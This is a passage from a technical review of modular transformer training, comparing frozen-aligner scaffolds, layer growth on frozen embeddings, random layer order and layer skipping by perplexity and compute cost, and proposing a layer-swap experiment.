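| Blocks joined, no further training | 19.3 | 157.9 | 36.2 |
| Blocks joined, then 15,000 steps together | 15.9 | 189.4 | 40.1 |
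| Longer block training, then 30,000 steps together | 15.0 | 285.0 | 57.1 |

Matching the ordinary model took 6% more compute and 70% more text. The paper reports a smaller increase in text because its totals leave out the aligner's 10 billion tokens. The compute would fall below the ordinary model's if at least three separate models shared one aligner. The version with a perplexity of 15.9 took less training, but an ordinary model might have done as well with the same amount of training, and Sabry and colleagues did not test this.

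The score of 19.3 matters most for modularity because it was measured before the blocks had trained together. Without an aligner, perplexity was 38.9 with two blocks and 478.2 with four. With an aligner and the same training text for every block, it was 20.3 with two and 28.5 with four. The blocks without an aligner presumably trained directly between the embeddings and the output head, as Al-Zuraiqi's donors did. If so, this is the best evidence so far that blocks become incompatible because of that setup rather than because of separate training itself.

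Giving each block different text improved the two-block model with an aligner from 20.3 to 19.3, but worsened the one without an aligner from 38.9 to 50.4. Shared text may be a weak substitute for a shared scaffold.

Even so, 19.3 is only a small improvement on the four-layer aligner, which has a perplexity of 20.7 by itself with a third as many layers. With each of four other aligners, which were deeper or had more training, the joined model did worse than its own aligner. For example, an eight-layer aligner scored 16.4, and the 12 layers trained inside it scored 19.7. Part of the reason is that each block was trained on only 13 billion tokens. But the blocks probably also fit together imperfectly, and training them together repairs the fit.

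### Growing a model from the bottom up

*Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) trained layers in sequence instead of all at once. It trained three layers, froze them, added three new ones on top, and trained only the new layers and the output head. It repeated this until the model had nine layers.

The embeddings can stay frozen from the start. In one version, they come from images of the characters in each token. In another, each token's vector is just its number in the vocabulary, written as 16 binary digits and repeated 64 times to fill the 1,024 positions. These are the final perplexities:

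| Embeddings | Nine layers trained together | Nine layers grown in three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, from images of characters | 3.71 | 4.12 |
| Frozen, binary | 3.72 | 4.16 |
| Learned | 3.77 | 4.04 |

Growth raised perplexity by 7–12%, but it trained only 105 million parameters at a time, compared with 180.5 million when all nine layers trained together on frozen embeddings. Each figure comes from a single run, and Bochkov presents the work as a feasibility test that doesn't match ordinary training. Growth also doesn't require embeddings frozen from the start. In the last row, the embeddings trained with the first three layers and were then frozen.

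A longer run grew a model to 16 layers. The model scored 28.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Between growth stages, the run also adjusted all the layers with LoRA, so the lower ones did not stay fixed.

Bochkov describes frozen embeddings as a universal "docking port" for parts of models. The supporting experiment combined two models, one trained on English and Russian and the other on English and Chinese, by averaging their output scores. Output scores can be averaged for any two models with the same vocabulary, whether or not their embeddings match. Both models run in full, and no layer moves from one to the other.

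Fixed embeddings probably aren't enough to make higher layers portable. They fix the input to the first layer, but two models could still represent everything their layers add in different coordinates. Parra's results with models of code also suggest this. Retraining only their embeddings on English stories raised their brain-prediction scores by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.002 for the same amount of retraining on code, but their scores stayed below the story model's. In a grown model, layers 4 to 6 also train on the exact output of layers 1 to 3, so they may come to depend on it.

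### What each method holds fixed

The methods differ in what a layer can count on during training:

| Method | What training holds fixed | What it varies | Cost | Tested in a different model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | The set of layers | Every layer's neighbours | 7.4 points of accuracy in normal order | Yes, but only among siblings |
| Random skipping | The order | Which layers are present | Almost none, with less compute | No |
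| Frozen scaffold | The layers around each block | Only the block's own weights | 6% more compute and 70% more text for equal perplexity | Only in the joined model |
| Growth | All lower layers and, in most versions, the embeddings | Only the newest layers and the output head | 7–12% higher perplexity | No |

Training with layers in random order or randomly skipped forces each layer to accept a range of inputs. The scaffold and growth methods instead give each layer one stable input format. LegoNN similarly fixed a shared vocabulary as the interface between encoder and decoder. Ordinary training neither varies a layer's inputs in this way nor fixes their format, so any compatibility between layers, such as among the middle layers of Llama 2, is a by-product.

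The scaffold is the most promising way to exchange layers between separately trained models, because its blocks don't have to come from one trained model. If the aligner sets the format, any lower block trained inside the scaffold should work with any upper block trained inside it. To test this, an experimenter could train two 12-layer models with the same aligner but different random weights and different text, then exchange their upper halves. Perplexity should stay near 19.3 after the exchange.

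Researchers should repeat the exchange after each model's layers have trained together. That training lowers perplexity to 15, but it also lets the two halves adapt to each other without the aligner, which could make them as hard to exchange as ordinary layers.
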